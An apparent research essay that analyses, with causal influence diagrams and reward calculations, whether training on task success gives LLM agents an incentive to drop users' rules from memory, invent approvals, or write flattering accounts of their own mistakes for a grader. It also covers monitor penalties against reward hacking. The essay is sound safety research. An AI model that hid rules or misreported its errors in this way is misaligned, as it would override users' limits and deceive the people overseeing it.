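# Do reward-trained agents learn to forget, omit or distort what they store?

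## Memory that a model learns to manage, and what an incentive to forget means

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps. The model reads an instruction, calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results and chooses the next step. Long tasks produce more text than the model can process at once, so the agent needs memory to keep track of earlier events. At first, programmers wrote fixed rules for managing that memory or prompted the model to manage it. More recently, researchers have begun to train models to do this by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it leads to a high score. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, describe memory management as a trainable capability in its own right.

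The score used in training usually measures whether the task succeeded. Keeping a user's instruction not to delete anything, or a note that the agent broke something last week, may not raise that score and may even lower it. An agent trained on the score might therefore learn to omit such records from its memory, delete them, or write them down incorrectly. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, Du (2026) writes, "Learned forgetting could delete safety-critical information." Du lists this as an open concern and offers no experiment on it.

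### The window, the store and the summary

Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Anthropic's current models have windows of up to a million tokens. Instructions, messages and tool results use up this space. Even a large window requires selecting what to include, because accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, an effect known as context rot.

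Many agents also have a long-term store outside the window, such as a folder of files or a database. Du describes a loop in which the agent retrieves part of the store, acts on it together with the new input, and then updates the store based on what happened. The updated store shapes the next action, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps. *Memory Type Varies* (2026) lists ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NOOP (make no change) as the typical outputs of a trained memory policy, and retrieval brings entries back into the window. Commercial versions are similar. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets the model view, create, edit and delete files that persist between conversations.

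*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) describes how compaction shortens the history in the model's context window. When the history reaches a set length, the program uses a fixed prompt to have the model write a handoff summary of progress, key observations and possible next steps. The program then builds a new context from the original task instruction, the summary, and the last few interactions word for word, and removes everything else from the window. At the next compaction, the model summarises a text that already contains its previous summary.

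Designs differ in what they keep word for word, which affects whether a user's rule survives. Jiang and colleagues keep the task instruction intact. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and, by default, the last two turns, but the user's original request survives only through the summary. The summary prompt lists the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and next steps, but not limits on how the agent may do the task. A rule in the opening request therefore stays intact in Jiang and colleagues' design but depends on the summary in *CompactionRL*. A rule that the user adds halfway through depends on the summary in both designs once it is more than a few turns old.

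Users cannot always check the compacted history. OpenAI returns it as an encrypted item that it does not intend people to read. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can replace the default summarisation prompt when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. Some systems prompt the model to save content before compaction, including Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, Inspect compacts by default at 90% of the window and can warn the model beforehand to copy content into its memory files.

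### How a score reaches the words of a summary

An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on whether the task succeeded. The model makes many attempts, a program checks each result, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this method is noisy because it makes every token of a successful attempt more probable, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the answer.

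Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the expected reward J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where τ is a whole attempt and R(τ) is its reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each token in the two successes gets a weight of +0.75 and each token in the six failures gets −0.25, before any rescaling.

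When compaction is part of the attempt, the summary's tokens get the same weight in training as the other tokens. Jiang and colleagues describe this as the usual practice in recent work. Li and colleagues adopt it in a method that is now part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. They add no separate reward for the quality of the summary because, they argue, hand-made measures may miss details that matter for continuing the task.

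Suppose that one of the two successful attempts included a summary without the user's rule. The update raises the probability of the words the model wrote where the rule could have been, so later summaries become more likely to omit the rule, even though an omission has no token of its own to reward. A single case like this means little, since the omission may have had nothing to do with the success. Jiang and colleagues point out that many later actions, and perhaps further compactions, come between a summary and the final score, so the score is a noisy measure of any one summary. Over thousands of attempts, this noise tends to cancel. Training then makes omission steadily more likely only if summaries without the rule succeed more often than summaries with it.

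### Writer and reader

The memory writer is the model, or the part of its behaviour, that determines what is stored, changed, summarised or deleted. The reader is the model that later acts or answers using what the writer left. One model often plays both roles.

Li and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash fix software bugs in a sample of 200 tasks, changing only the model that wrote the summaries it read. It fixed 50.5% of the bugs with its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, and 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B. There was only about one summary per task. The gap between best and worst is thirteen bugs, and chance could account for part of it, but the result fits the expectation that a reader's success depends on what the writer includes.

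The reader can be frozen, so that its weights stay fixed while the writer learns, or co-trained with the writer on the same reward. Both arrangements exist. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that trains only the context manager, and *Memory Type Varies* describes memory policies that researchers often pair with a separately trained answering agent. If a frozen reader starts to break a rule more often on the same tasks, the cause lies in what the writer gives it, because the reader itself hasn't changed. A co-trained reader may instead have learned to ignore a rule that is still in memory.

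### What can go missing

Three kinds of record matter here: rules, mistakes and corrections. Suppose an agent spends a week moving a company's customer data to a new database. On Monday the user gives it a rule, "Do not delete anything until I approve," which limits how the agent may do the task but doesn't change the goal. On Tuesday the agent makes a mistake, overwriting a table that it then has to restore from a backup. On Wednesday the agent blames a failing test on the network, and the user corrects it, replying that the agent's own change caused the failure.

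The agent can omit, delete or distort each record before Friday. Omission means that the record never enters memory, as when Monday's summary covers the progress made but leaves out the rule. Deletion means that the agent removes an entry it had stored, for example by dropping the line about the overwritten table while tidying its notes on Thursday. Distortion means that the entry remains but its content changes, as when Wednesday's correction becomes "test failures: network problem, resolved". Distortion is arguably the worst for the reader, because there is no gap to prompt a question.

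Agents' memories ordinarily include constraints and notes about mistakes. Huang and colleagues list constraints, along with goals and preferences, among the things that user-centred memory stores, and Anthropic lists "mistakes to avoid" among the notes that its coding agent, Claude Code, writes for itself. In a February 2026 incident outside the laboratory, by the user's account, an agent began deleting email after compaction had dropped an instruction to wait.

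### Incentive, behaviour, intention

"Incentive" here has the narrow meaning given by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*: an incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance, for example reward. Such an incentive is a property of the reward and the situation, and one can establish it without looking inside any model. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) similarly ask what an optimal policy would do, given an objective and an environment.

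An incentive for a behaviour does not guarantee that a real system will learn it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish incentives that are present from those that are revealed, which the learner would come to act on given enough capacity and experience, and those that are pursued, which the learner does act on. In their small test of this difference, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for the current step is zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other less variable at the next step, which reduces future errors. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. When the researchers added an outer loop that trained several copies and replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest, learners often did, although the measure of performance was the same.

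For memory, Li and colleagues also trained a variant that excludes the summary's tokens from the update, so the final score cannot directly reinforce a summary for what it leaves out. The task and the reward stay the same, and the incentive to forget remains.

A reward also can't strengthen a behaviour until the model produces it. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) compared two ways of giving an agent memory under the same training: ordinary file commands, which the base model already produced readily, and six special memory tools, to which it assigned lower probability. The model produced working file commands from the first quarter of training, but its calls to the special tools were almost all malformed. As the paper puts it, "reinforcement can build only on what the policy emits". By the same reasoning, a model that never writes a false account of its own mistake can't be rewarded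 for doing so. This obstacle doesn't apply to omission, because every summary leaves out most of the history, so versions with and without a given rule are likely to appear from the start.

An incentive also does not imply an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for intention. An agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action guaranteed the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if he were sure of getting it anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, since he would still have lit the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

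The same test applies to a summary that omits the deletion rule. Suppose the reader would act without the rule whatever the summary contained. If a complete summary would then have served the writer equally well, the purpose of the omission was to keep the reader ignorant of the rule. If the shorter summary would still have served the writer better, for example because it left room for a useful file path, the reader's ignorance was a side effect. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of how the writer behaves when circumstances change, which a single omission cannot provide.

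### Other reasons for a missing record

A record can disappear for reasons unrelated to reward, but the first step is to check whether it is missing at all. Du points out that a wrong answer may come from the write path, compression or retrieval, but also from poor reasoning over a record that the agent retrieved correctly.

If the record really is gone, lack of space may be the cause. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) treats this problem formally. Under a storage limit, the agent must choose what to keep before it learns what later queries will need, so even a very good writer will sometimes discard an item that turns out to matter. A limit on loading can also keep a record from the reader. At startup, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of its notes, whichever limit comes first, so a rule further down is stored but does not reach the reader at that point.

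Low salience may also explain why an agent loses stored details. Du describes "summarization drift", in which each round of compression drops details that came up rarely. In the survey's hypothetical example, an agent handles 50 interactions a day and has gone through at least three summary cycles after a week. An instruction from the first day, never to call the production database directly, may survive the first cycle and be gone by the third. Du says the example mirrors reported problems in deployed systems, but this kind of loss doesn't require training on a reward.

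The writer may also have misread the record, taking "Until I approve" to be satisfied once the user had approved a single deletion. A note that deletions are now allowed would then be a distortion caused by misunderstanding. Or the writer may have reasonably judged that the record no longer mattered, as with a rule about a project that ended last month. Stores fill up with old addresses and solved problems, and Du regards forgetting as essential for robustness, privacy and efficiency. In its suggested prompt for its memory tool, Anthropic tells the model that it can delete files that are no longer relevant.

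These explanations predict different things. If the rule is lost for lack of space, it should be lost less often when the writer has more room. If it is lost because it has low salience, a fact that is equally short and rare but helps with the task should be lost about as often. If reward causes the loss, the rule should be lost more often as training continues, and that rate should change when the reward changes, with the tasks and space held constant.

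The first question is whether, and under what conditions, a reward for task success creates an incentive to omit, delete or distort rules, mistakes and corrections. The second is whether systems trained on such a reward act on that incentive. Analysing the reward and the situation can answer the first question without training a model. The second needs experiments, and the most useful ones compare the same writer before and after training, or under two different rewards.

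## What incentive analysis predicts about storing a record

The task and reward together determine what an optimal memory writer would store, so we can work out much about its incentives to forget before training a model. The usual tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to find which facts an agent has an incentive to observe and which parts of its surroundings it has an incentive to control. Both incentives matter for memory, since a writer may drop a rule either because knowing it adds no reward or because a reader gets more reward without knowing it.

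### Drawing the writer and the reader

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A chance node stands for something the agent doesn't choose, such as whether the user gave a rule. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, and a utility node for a quantity the agent maximises, here the reward. An arrow from another node into a decision node, called an information link, means the agent knows the other node's value when it chooses. Probabilities and payoffs are specified separately, and many different sets of them fit the same diagram.

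In the earlier example of the week-long database migration, let R be whether the user gave the rule against deleting anything before approval, and let T be the other facts the writer has learned that bear on the task, such as where the backup is. M is the text the writer stores, A is what the reader does on Friday, and U is the reward. For simplicity, the writer writes only once. Information links run from R and T to M because the writer knows both when it writes. An arrow runs from M to A because the reader acts on what it reads. Arrows run from A and T to U because success depends on the action and on the facts. The main path is therefore R → M → A → U.

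There is no arrow from R to U if the reward depends only on the outcome and the success test doesn't check for deletions. Much of the analysis below depends on there being no such arrow. There would be one if the reward included a path penalty for breaking the rule, or if the success test happened to check that the old tables were still there.

When the reader is frozen, A counts as a chance node even though a model produces it. The writer then makes the only decision in the diagram, so the simplest criteria apply.

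### What it pays to know and what it pays to control

A fact's value of information is how much the best achievable expected reward rises when a decision can depend on that fact. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) illustrates this with a coin flip. An agent earns 1 for calling the coin correctly and 0 otherwise. It can always earn 1 if it sees the coin, but no policy earns more than 0.5 on average if it doesn't, so the value of seeing the coin is 0.5.

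In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove a test for this that needs only the arrows. Take a diagram with one decision D and a fact X that D doesn't influence. X can have positive value of information if and only if X is still connected to some utility node downstream of D after one holds fixed D itself and everything else the agent observes. "Connected" has a technical meaning here, known as d-connection. One traces a path between the two nodes, following arrows in either direction, and looks for blockages:

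- A fixed node blocks a path that runs straight through it (→ W →) or that leaves it in both directions (← W →).
- A node where two arrows meet (→ W ←) blocks the path unless one fixes that node or something downstream of it.

The second item is less obvious. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated, but both can set off an alarm. Once you know that the alarm rang, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely, so holding the alarm's state fixed makes the two statistically dependent.

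In the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a program recommends how many calories a user should eat. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker, which is useful because it reflects how active the user is. It also sees an estimate of walking distance that the tracker computes from the steps. This estimate is useless to the program because it adds no information about the user's activity beyond the step count.

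Roughly, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its effect on X, taken separately from all its other effects, makes a difference to expected reward. The formal definition requires this to hold under every optimal policy. A diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. For example, a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks has a path from posts through the user's opinions to clicks. It may therefore gain by shifting those opinions, perhaps because more emotional users are easier to predict. The definition excludes side effects, so there is no such incentive on X if every optimal policy changes X but X has no influence on the reward.

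In both tests, a negative result is more conclusive than a positive one, because it rules out the incentive for every set of numbers that fits the arrows. A positive result means only that some such set would produce the incentive.

### Indifference

By the first test, knowing the rule has no value to the writer, because the only two paths from the rule, R, to the reward, U, are blocked. The path R → M → A → U is blocked at M, which the test holds fixed. Fixing M opens the other path, R → M ← T → U, because two arrows meet at M. But the writer also observes T, so the test holds T fixed too, and this blocks the path. Some optimal writer therefore stores exactly the same text whether or not the user gave the rule.

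Carey and colleagues mention the same consequence for safety in general: if no path leads from a human overseer's corrective instruction to an observation that matters for the reward, some optimal policies ignore the instruction. Everitt and colleagues call the opposite case, in which every optimal policy responds to a variable, a "response incentive", and they note that designers may want one on a shutdown button. A user would want one on the rule for the same reason, but there can't be one in this diagram.

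So far, though, the result only permits forgetting. If the reader earns the same reward with or without the rule, a writer that faithfully copies every rule is also optimal. Let v(m) be the expected reward when the memory contains m, and suppose that adding the rule r leaves this reward unchanged, so that v(m + r) = v(m). If storing the rule then carries a penalty k, however small, omitting it is better by k. When the summary has a length limit, k is the reward that the line displaced by the rule would have earned. When there is room to spare, k may be zero, and the reward then favors neither storing nor omitting the rule.

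A positive value of information doesn't guarantee that a record survives either, because the information may be worth less than the cost of keeping it. Lauritzen and Nilsson, in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, give a fictitious example of a breeder who keeps a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and may treat it with an injection that costs 100 kroner. A breeder who remembers all earlier tests and treatments can expect 729 kroner per pig, compared with 727 for one who keeps no records and decides each month on that month's test alone. Keeping records therefore loses money if it costs more than 2 kroner per pig.

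An agent is indifferent to storing a rule only if the rule has no other connection to the reward, and real rules and corrections often have one. A user may forbid deletions because the old tables feed another system. If the success test depends on that system, the rule is evidence about what will succeed. In the diagram, R and U then share a cause, and the rule can be worth storing. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) analyses a related case in which a human suggests actions to an AI system whose reward depends on something it can't observe directly. The suggestions can have positive value because the system can learn about its reward from them.

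An outcome reward should therefore affect the three kinds of record differently. Wednesday's correction, that the agent's own change caused the failing test, helps the reader fix the test, so a writer has reason to keep it. A correction about conduct, such as "you should have asked me first", raises the reward only if the score reflects whether the agent asks. The note about Tuesday's overwritten table is worth keeping to the extent that it prevents a repeat that would lower the reward. If the backup fully repaired the damage and the same mistake is unlikely to recur, keeping the note does not raise the reward.

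### Steering the reader

Now suppose that the frozen reader obeys any rule it finds in memory, and that deleting the old tables is the only way to free enough disk space to finish on time. If the rule is in memory, the reader waits for approval and the task fails, whereas without the rule it deletes the tables and the task succeeds. So v(m + r) is less than v(m), and omitting the rule increases reward even when storing it carries no penalty.

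The relevant incentive is an instrumental control incentive on the reader's action, which the diagram allows because the path M → A → U runs from the writer's decision through that action to the reward. This path is not a problem in itself, since it exists whenever memory is useful. A note that gives the location of the backup, for example, also works by changing what the reader does. Adding a node B for whether the reader believes that a rule is in force isolates the troubling case, M → B → A → U. A writer that gains by keeping B false has an incentive to keep the reader ignorant of the rule.

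With the same arrows in the diagram, the writer can instead have an incentive to keep the rule, perhaps even to state it more forcefully than the user did. If the reader needs the old tables later in the task, deleting them ruins the outcome, so a reader that sees the rule scores higher.

A writer can steer the reader by omission without attending to the rule. The value of information of R is still zero in this diagram, because the path from R hasn't changed. A writer that never stores restrictions keeps the reader just as ignorant of the inconvenient rules as one that drops only those. Training could therefore produce a general habit of leaving restrictions out of summaries, since that habit would also earn the steering reward.

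A false record can influence the reader even when omitting a rule cannot. Some systems, such as the design by Jiang and colleagues, keep the user's opening instruction word for word, so the reader sees any rule in it whatever the summary contains. Leaving the rule out of the summary then has no effect, but a false line such as "user approved the deletions on Tuesday" would still release the reader from it. In the diagram, the reader's direct view of the rule adds an arrow from R to A, creating a path R → A → U that bypasses M. Knowing the rule can now be valuable to the writer, because a false approval helps only when there is a rule to cancel and otherwise wastes space. A writer can omit rules without tracking them, but it has to track them to place false approvals only where they help. Finding approvals invented mainly where a rule would have blocked the action would therefore be much better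 evidence of steering than finding rules missing.

### Writing for the scorer

Both routes so far assume that the reward comes from what the agent does in the world, but sometimes whoever assigns the score also reads the memory. A grading model may see the agent's notes in the transcript, or a user may rate the week's work after reading only the handoff summary. We can represent this by adding a node J for the scorer's judgement, with arrows from M to J and from J to U. The path M → J → U, which doesn't pass through the reader, gives the writer an instrumental control incentive on the judgement.

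Reward-trained agents have the most incentive to omit or distort records of their own mistakes. The note "Overwrote the customer table, restored it from backup" is useful to a colleague but may lose points with a grader, while "Customer table verified against backup" makes the same episode sound like diligence. User corrections create the same incentive, since each one is evidence that the agent got something wrong. So does a rule the agent has already broken, if the scorer knows of the rule only from the memory, because omitting the rule also hides the breach.

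Reward tampering means influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing what the reward is supposed to measure. The AI researcher Stuart Russell hypothesised that an advanced system would try to manipulate its objective function or its human overseer. Everitt and colleagues interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the objective or on the overseer's behaviour. In the crude version, an agent edits the code that computes its score. A misleading note instead changes the code's input, which needs no special access because writing notes is part of the agent's job.

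An accurate, well-organised summary also improves a grader's opinion, which is unobjectionable. How much a false summary can raise the score depends on what else the grader sees. If the grader has the full command log, J depends on what happened as well as on M, and the false line about the customer table may lower the score. If the grader sees only the summary, J depends on M alone, so the most favourable account the grader will believe earns the highest score.

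The two kinds of control incentive respond to different changes in the set-up, which should help distinguish them. Hiding the memory from the scorer removes the incentive to write for the scorer but not the incentive to steer the reader. If the task instead ends right after the final note, no reader acts on that note, so the agent has no incentive to use it for steering but still has an incentive to write for the scorer.

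### When the reader learns as well

With a co-trained reader, A becomes a decision node and the arrow from M to A becomes an information link. At the optimum, steering disappears because a reader that maximises the reward won't give any up to follow a rule that doesn't affect the reward, so the writer gains nothing by hiding the rule. This offers the user little reassurance, because the rule may be stored accurately and the reader may still disregard it.

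Before training reaches that optimum, the order in which the writer and reader learn matters. Most readers start out fairly obedient, so at that stage omitting a rule raises reward, just as it does with a frozen reader. If the writer learns to omit rules first, the reader seldom sees one and may stay obedient. If the reader learns to ignore rules first, the writer has no reason to omit them. Both systems break the rule equally often in normal use, but if someone typed the rule into memory by hand, the first reader would obey it and the second would still break it.

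Van Merwijk and colleagues extend the single-decision value-of-information test to several decisions. Their test removes every information link that fails the single-decision test, then checks the remaining links again, because removing one link can make another useless. It repeats this until no link fails. They prove that an observation can have positive value exactly when its link survives. The proof covers only "soluble" diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that each has a best policy that doesn't depend on the policies followed at earlier decisions.

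Memory is not soluble whenever the writer uses it to pass on a fact that affects the reward and that the reader can't see for itself, which is the main reason for having a memory. Suppose the writer stores "K7" to mean that the backup is on the second server. The reader's best response to "K7" depends on what the writer uses it to mean, and so on the writer's policy. The problem is harder to see when notes are in ordinary English, because the writer and reader start with a shared language.

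Lauritzen and Nilsson's result doesn't require solubility. Standard influence diagrams assume "no forgetting", meaning that the decision-maker remembers everything it has observed and done. Their limited-memory influence diagrams drop this assumption and include information links only for what the decision-maker knows when it decides, so they can represent a forgetful agent, or several agents that share only part of what they know. In these diagrams, soluble or not, removing an information link that fails the test doesn't lower the best achievable reward. The link from R to M fails it for the same reason as before, since making the reader a decision-maker adds no path from the rule to the reward. Indifference therefore holds for a co-trained reader as well as a frozen one.

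When the reward does depend on the rule, storing a record can increase it. Carey and colleagues study a small diagram in which a first decision sees a random bit and a second decision sees only the first. The reward is 1 if the second decision matches the bit. If both decisions copy what they see, the reward is always 1, but without the link between them the best average is 0.5. Earlier graphical tests could not settle whether this link could matter. If the bit represents whether the user gave the rule, and the first decision is the stored record, then the record adds half the maximum reward.

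Even then, training may not find the good solution. Suppose the writer always stores 0 and the reader always answers 0, for an average reward of 0.5. Changing only the writer gains nothing because the reader ignores the note, and changing only the reader gains nothing because the note carries no information. Lauritzen and Nilsson call such a combination a local maximum, and their own method, which improves one policy at a time, can stop there. Reinforcement learning tries random variations and can update both models together, so it may well escape. But a co-trained pair could still lose rules that would increase the reward if kept, because the reader never learned to use them. In that case, the missing rules would not be evidence of an incentive to forget.

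Leaving information out of a record can be harmless when it is available elsewhere. van Merwijk and colleagues describe a diagram in which the same random bit is available to both an early and a late decision, and only the late one has to match it. The early decision doesn't need to depend on the bit, because the late one can use it directly. Similarly, if the system keeps the opening instruction word for word, repeating the rule in the summary may not increase the reward, even if every breach is punished. An experimenter who counts rules in summaries therefore has to check what else the summary's reader can see.

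### The case that more information can't hurt

Decision theory gives a serious reason to doubt that a reward could favour forgetting. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of the best decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to two earlier sources, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. If the writer and the reader are one agent pursuing one reward, a fuller memory should help that agent or make no difference.

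The proof is short. Let e range over the possible results of looking at some piece of evidence, with probabilities P(e), and let a range over the available acts. An agent that decides without looking picks one act for all cases and gets

max over a of Σ P(e) · E[U | a, e].

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result and gets

Σ P(e) · max over a of E[U | a, e].

An agent's expected payoff is at least as high when it chooses an act after seeing the result as when it chooses beforehand, because the best act for each result is at least as good as any act fixed in advance. The expected payoff is strictly higher if some result would lead the agent to a better act than the one it would have chosen without seeing the result.

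The argument assumes that looking does not itself reduce utility or change anything that affects how well the acts turn out. It also assumes that whoever acts on the evidence updates correctly and then maximises the same U as in the formula. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and goes through the proof's assumptions. For memory, each route to a bad record violates a different one of these assumptions.

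The inequality allows for indifference, since its two sides are equal when no result would change the best act, as with a rule that the reward ignores. But it also assumes that storing information takes nothing away from the agent. This assumption fails when a summary has a length limit, because each line takes the place of another. If recording the rule adds no reward, even a small loss from displacing another line is enough to favor leaving the rule out.

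Steering violates the assumption of a single aim. The frozen reader sees the rule and obeys it instead of choosing the act that maximises U. In the second formula, the act the reader actually chooses therefore replaces the maximum, and the sum can fall below what a reader without the rule would earn. The writer is then storing records for a reader with different priorities. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled a human version of this in 2002, in which a person whose later self will be too ready to give up can gain by forgetting bad news about their own ability, because a more confident later self keeps trying. Their model concerns a conflict between a person's earlier and later preferences, whereas the frozen reader's conflict is between the score and habits acquired in earlier training. Obeying users' rules is among the habits its developers most wanted.

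Good's theorem assumes that observing something changes nothing else. That assumption fails when the scorer reads the agent's record, because keeping a record of a mistake then changes the reward directly, even if the record also helps the agent act. The theorem covers one agent facing nature and gives no guarantee once someone else responds to what the agent retains.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) works out several games of that kind, using an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. In one, a buyer won't pay for a secret before inspecting it, but has no reason to pay afterward. If the buyer can commit to forgetting the secret unless the sale goes through, the sale becomes possible and both sides can gain. The pill has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, but it helps because the other player knows about the forgetting and behaves differently. A writer that slants its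 notes for a grader is in nearly the opposite position, since it usually gains only while the grader doesn't know that something is missing.

Good's theorem is still useful for checking loose arguments. Anyone who claims that a reward favours forgetting should be able to identify a penalty on storage, a difference in aims or a scorer who reads the notes. If a co-trained writer and reader share one reward, storage carries no penalty, the reader knows how to use what it reads, and nobody scores the memory, then full records do at least as well as partial ones, and any loss of rules needs another explanation.

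### Size, and whether training gets there

The causal diagram doesn't show how strong any of these incentives is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the relative strength of incentives, that the method requires knowing the causal relationships beforehand, and that relationships that change over time are hard to express in diagrams. The path from memory through the reader's action to the reward looks the same whether the rule blocks success in one task out of two or one in ten thousand. Calculating an incentive's strength requires knowing how often the rule blocks success, how reliably the reader obeys it, and how much storing a line of memory reduces the reward.

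The causal relationships are easier to know here than in most applications, because the designers choose what the reader sees and what the score depends on. But they can be wrong about the score. A success test that seems to ignore deletions may fail whenever a certain table is missing, and a grader meant to judge only the final database may have the agent's notes in its context window. In each case, the true causal diagram has an arrow that the designers didn't draw. The first arrow gives the agent an incentive to retain the rule, and the second gives it an incentive to write a flattering record.

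The arrows also don't determine what a trained model will do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour that assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. All the results above concern optimal policies. A real learner may fall short of these, as Krueger and colleagues' number-predicting learners did under ordinary gradient descent.

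## A calculation: how much reward a dropped rule can bring

In an invented example, a user tells an agent to clear out an inbox but to ask before deleting anything. The task succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent deletes messages at once, and 0.6 if it asks first, because the user may reply too late. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, whether or not the agent asked. Storing a line about permission reduces the reward by 0.02, whether the line is true or false.

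### The reward for each record

A co-trained reader that has learned to ignore the rule deletes immediately, regardless of what the memory contains. The reward is then 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 if the writer keeps the rule and 0.90 if it omits it. Omitting the rule therefore gains the writer only the 0.02 storage penalty it avoids, as in the case of indifference.

The result is very different if a frozen reader obeys a stored rule 95% of the time. Keeping the rule then earns 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.595. Omitting it still earns 0.90 if the reader deletes at once when it finds no rule. The gain from omission is 0.305, of which 0.285 comes from changing the reader's behavior and 0.02 from saved storage.

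Many models would sometimes ask before deleting someone's email, even without a rule. Suppose the frozen reader asks first 40% of the time when its memory doesn't mention permission. Omission then earns 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.78. A false record that the user approved the deletions stops the reader from asking and earns 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, so distortion now earns more reward than omission.

| Reader | Keep the rule | Omit it | Store a false approval |
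|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained, ignores the rule | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Frozen, never asks without a rule | 0.595 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Frozen, asks 40% of the time without a rule | 0.595 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Let a be the probability that the reader asks when the rule is in memory, and b the probability that it asks when memory contains nothing about permission. Let D and S be the chances of success when it deletes at once and when it asks, and k the cost of storage. Then

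gain from omitting the rule = (a − b)(D − S) + k.

Most of the gain comes from the first term, which requires both a reader that responds to the record and a rule that lowers the chance of success. The gain falls to 0.02 if asking does not lower that chance (S = D), or if the reader asks 95% of the time with or without the rule. If the success test catches wrongly deleted messages, so that deleting at once succeeds only half the time, the gain with the first frozen reader becomes 0.95 × (0.5 − 0.6) + 0.02 = −0.075, and the writer gets more reward by keeping the rule.

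The storage penalty of 0.02 is probably too large for a one-line rule. In *Memory as Action*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) train agents that answer research questions and can delete earlier steps from their own context. An attempt earns 1 for success, −0.1 for exceeding a limit such as 20,000 tokens of context, and 0 otherwise. Under that reward, storing a rule would lower the average reward by 0.02 only if it turned about one attempt in 55 from a success into an overrun.

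### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a monitor detects each deletion made without asking with probability d, and the trainers deduct L from the reward when it does. With the frozen reader that never asks without a rule, omitting the rule now earns 0.90 − Ld. Keeping the rule earns 0.595 − 0.05Ld, because the reader still breaks it 5% of the time. Keeping the rule therefore earns more when 0.95Ld exceeds 0.305, or when Ld exceeds about 0.32.

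With a perfect monitor, the penalty L therefore needs to be only about a third of the reward for success. If the monitor detects one violation in five, L must exceed about 1.6, and a successful attempt that gets caught then scores −0.6, well below an honest failure. False alarms raise the threshold further because they also punish the reader that asks. If this monitor also wrongly flags 5% of the attempts in which the reader asked, L must exceed about 2.1.

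Results from training experiments on tasks other than memory broadly fit this kind of expected-reward calculation. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, and performance after training with such monitors was consistent with this difference. Penalties with a low weight or a low detection rate did not reduce cheating.

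The threshold may not be sharp in practice. *hacktrace* (2026) describes runs in which the largest possible deduction equalled the reward for passing, so a detected shortcut could still score better than an honest failure. After 120 steps, the cheating rate was still 30–39%. Longer training reduced it to zero with one monitor but left it at about 51% with another.

A small penalty can be enough to discourage cheating when honest work earns a similar reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles in which they could tamper with the test file or the problem itself. Deducting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a detected cheat held the cheating rate below 20% in every case, and larger deductions lowered it further. With the smallest deduction, a detected cheat still earned a reward of 0.75, but the same model could earn about 0.78 honestly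 when its earlier training data contained no cheating.

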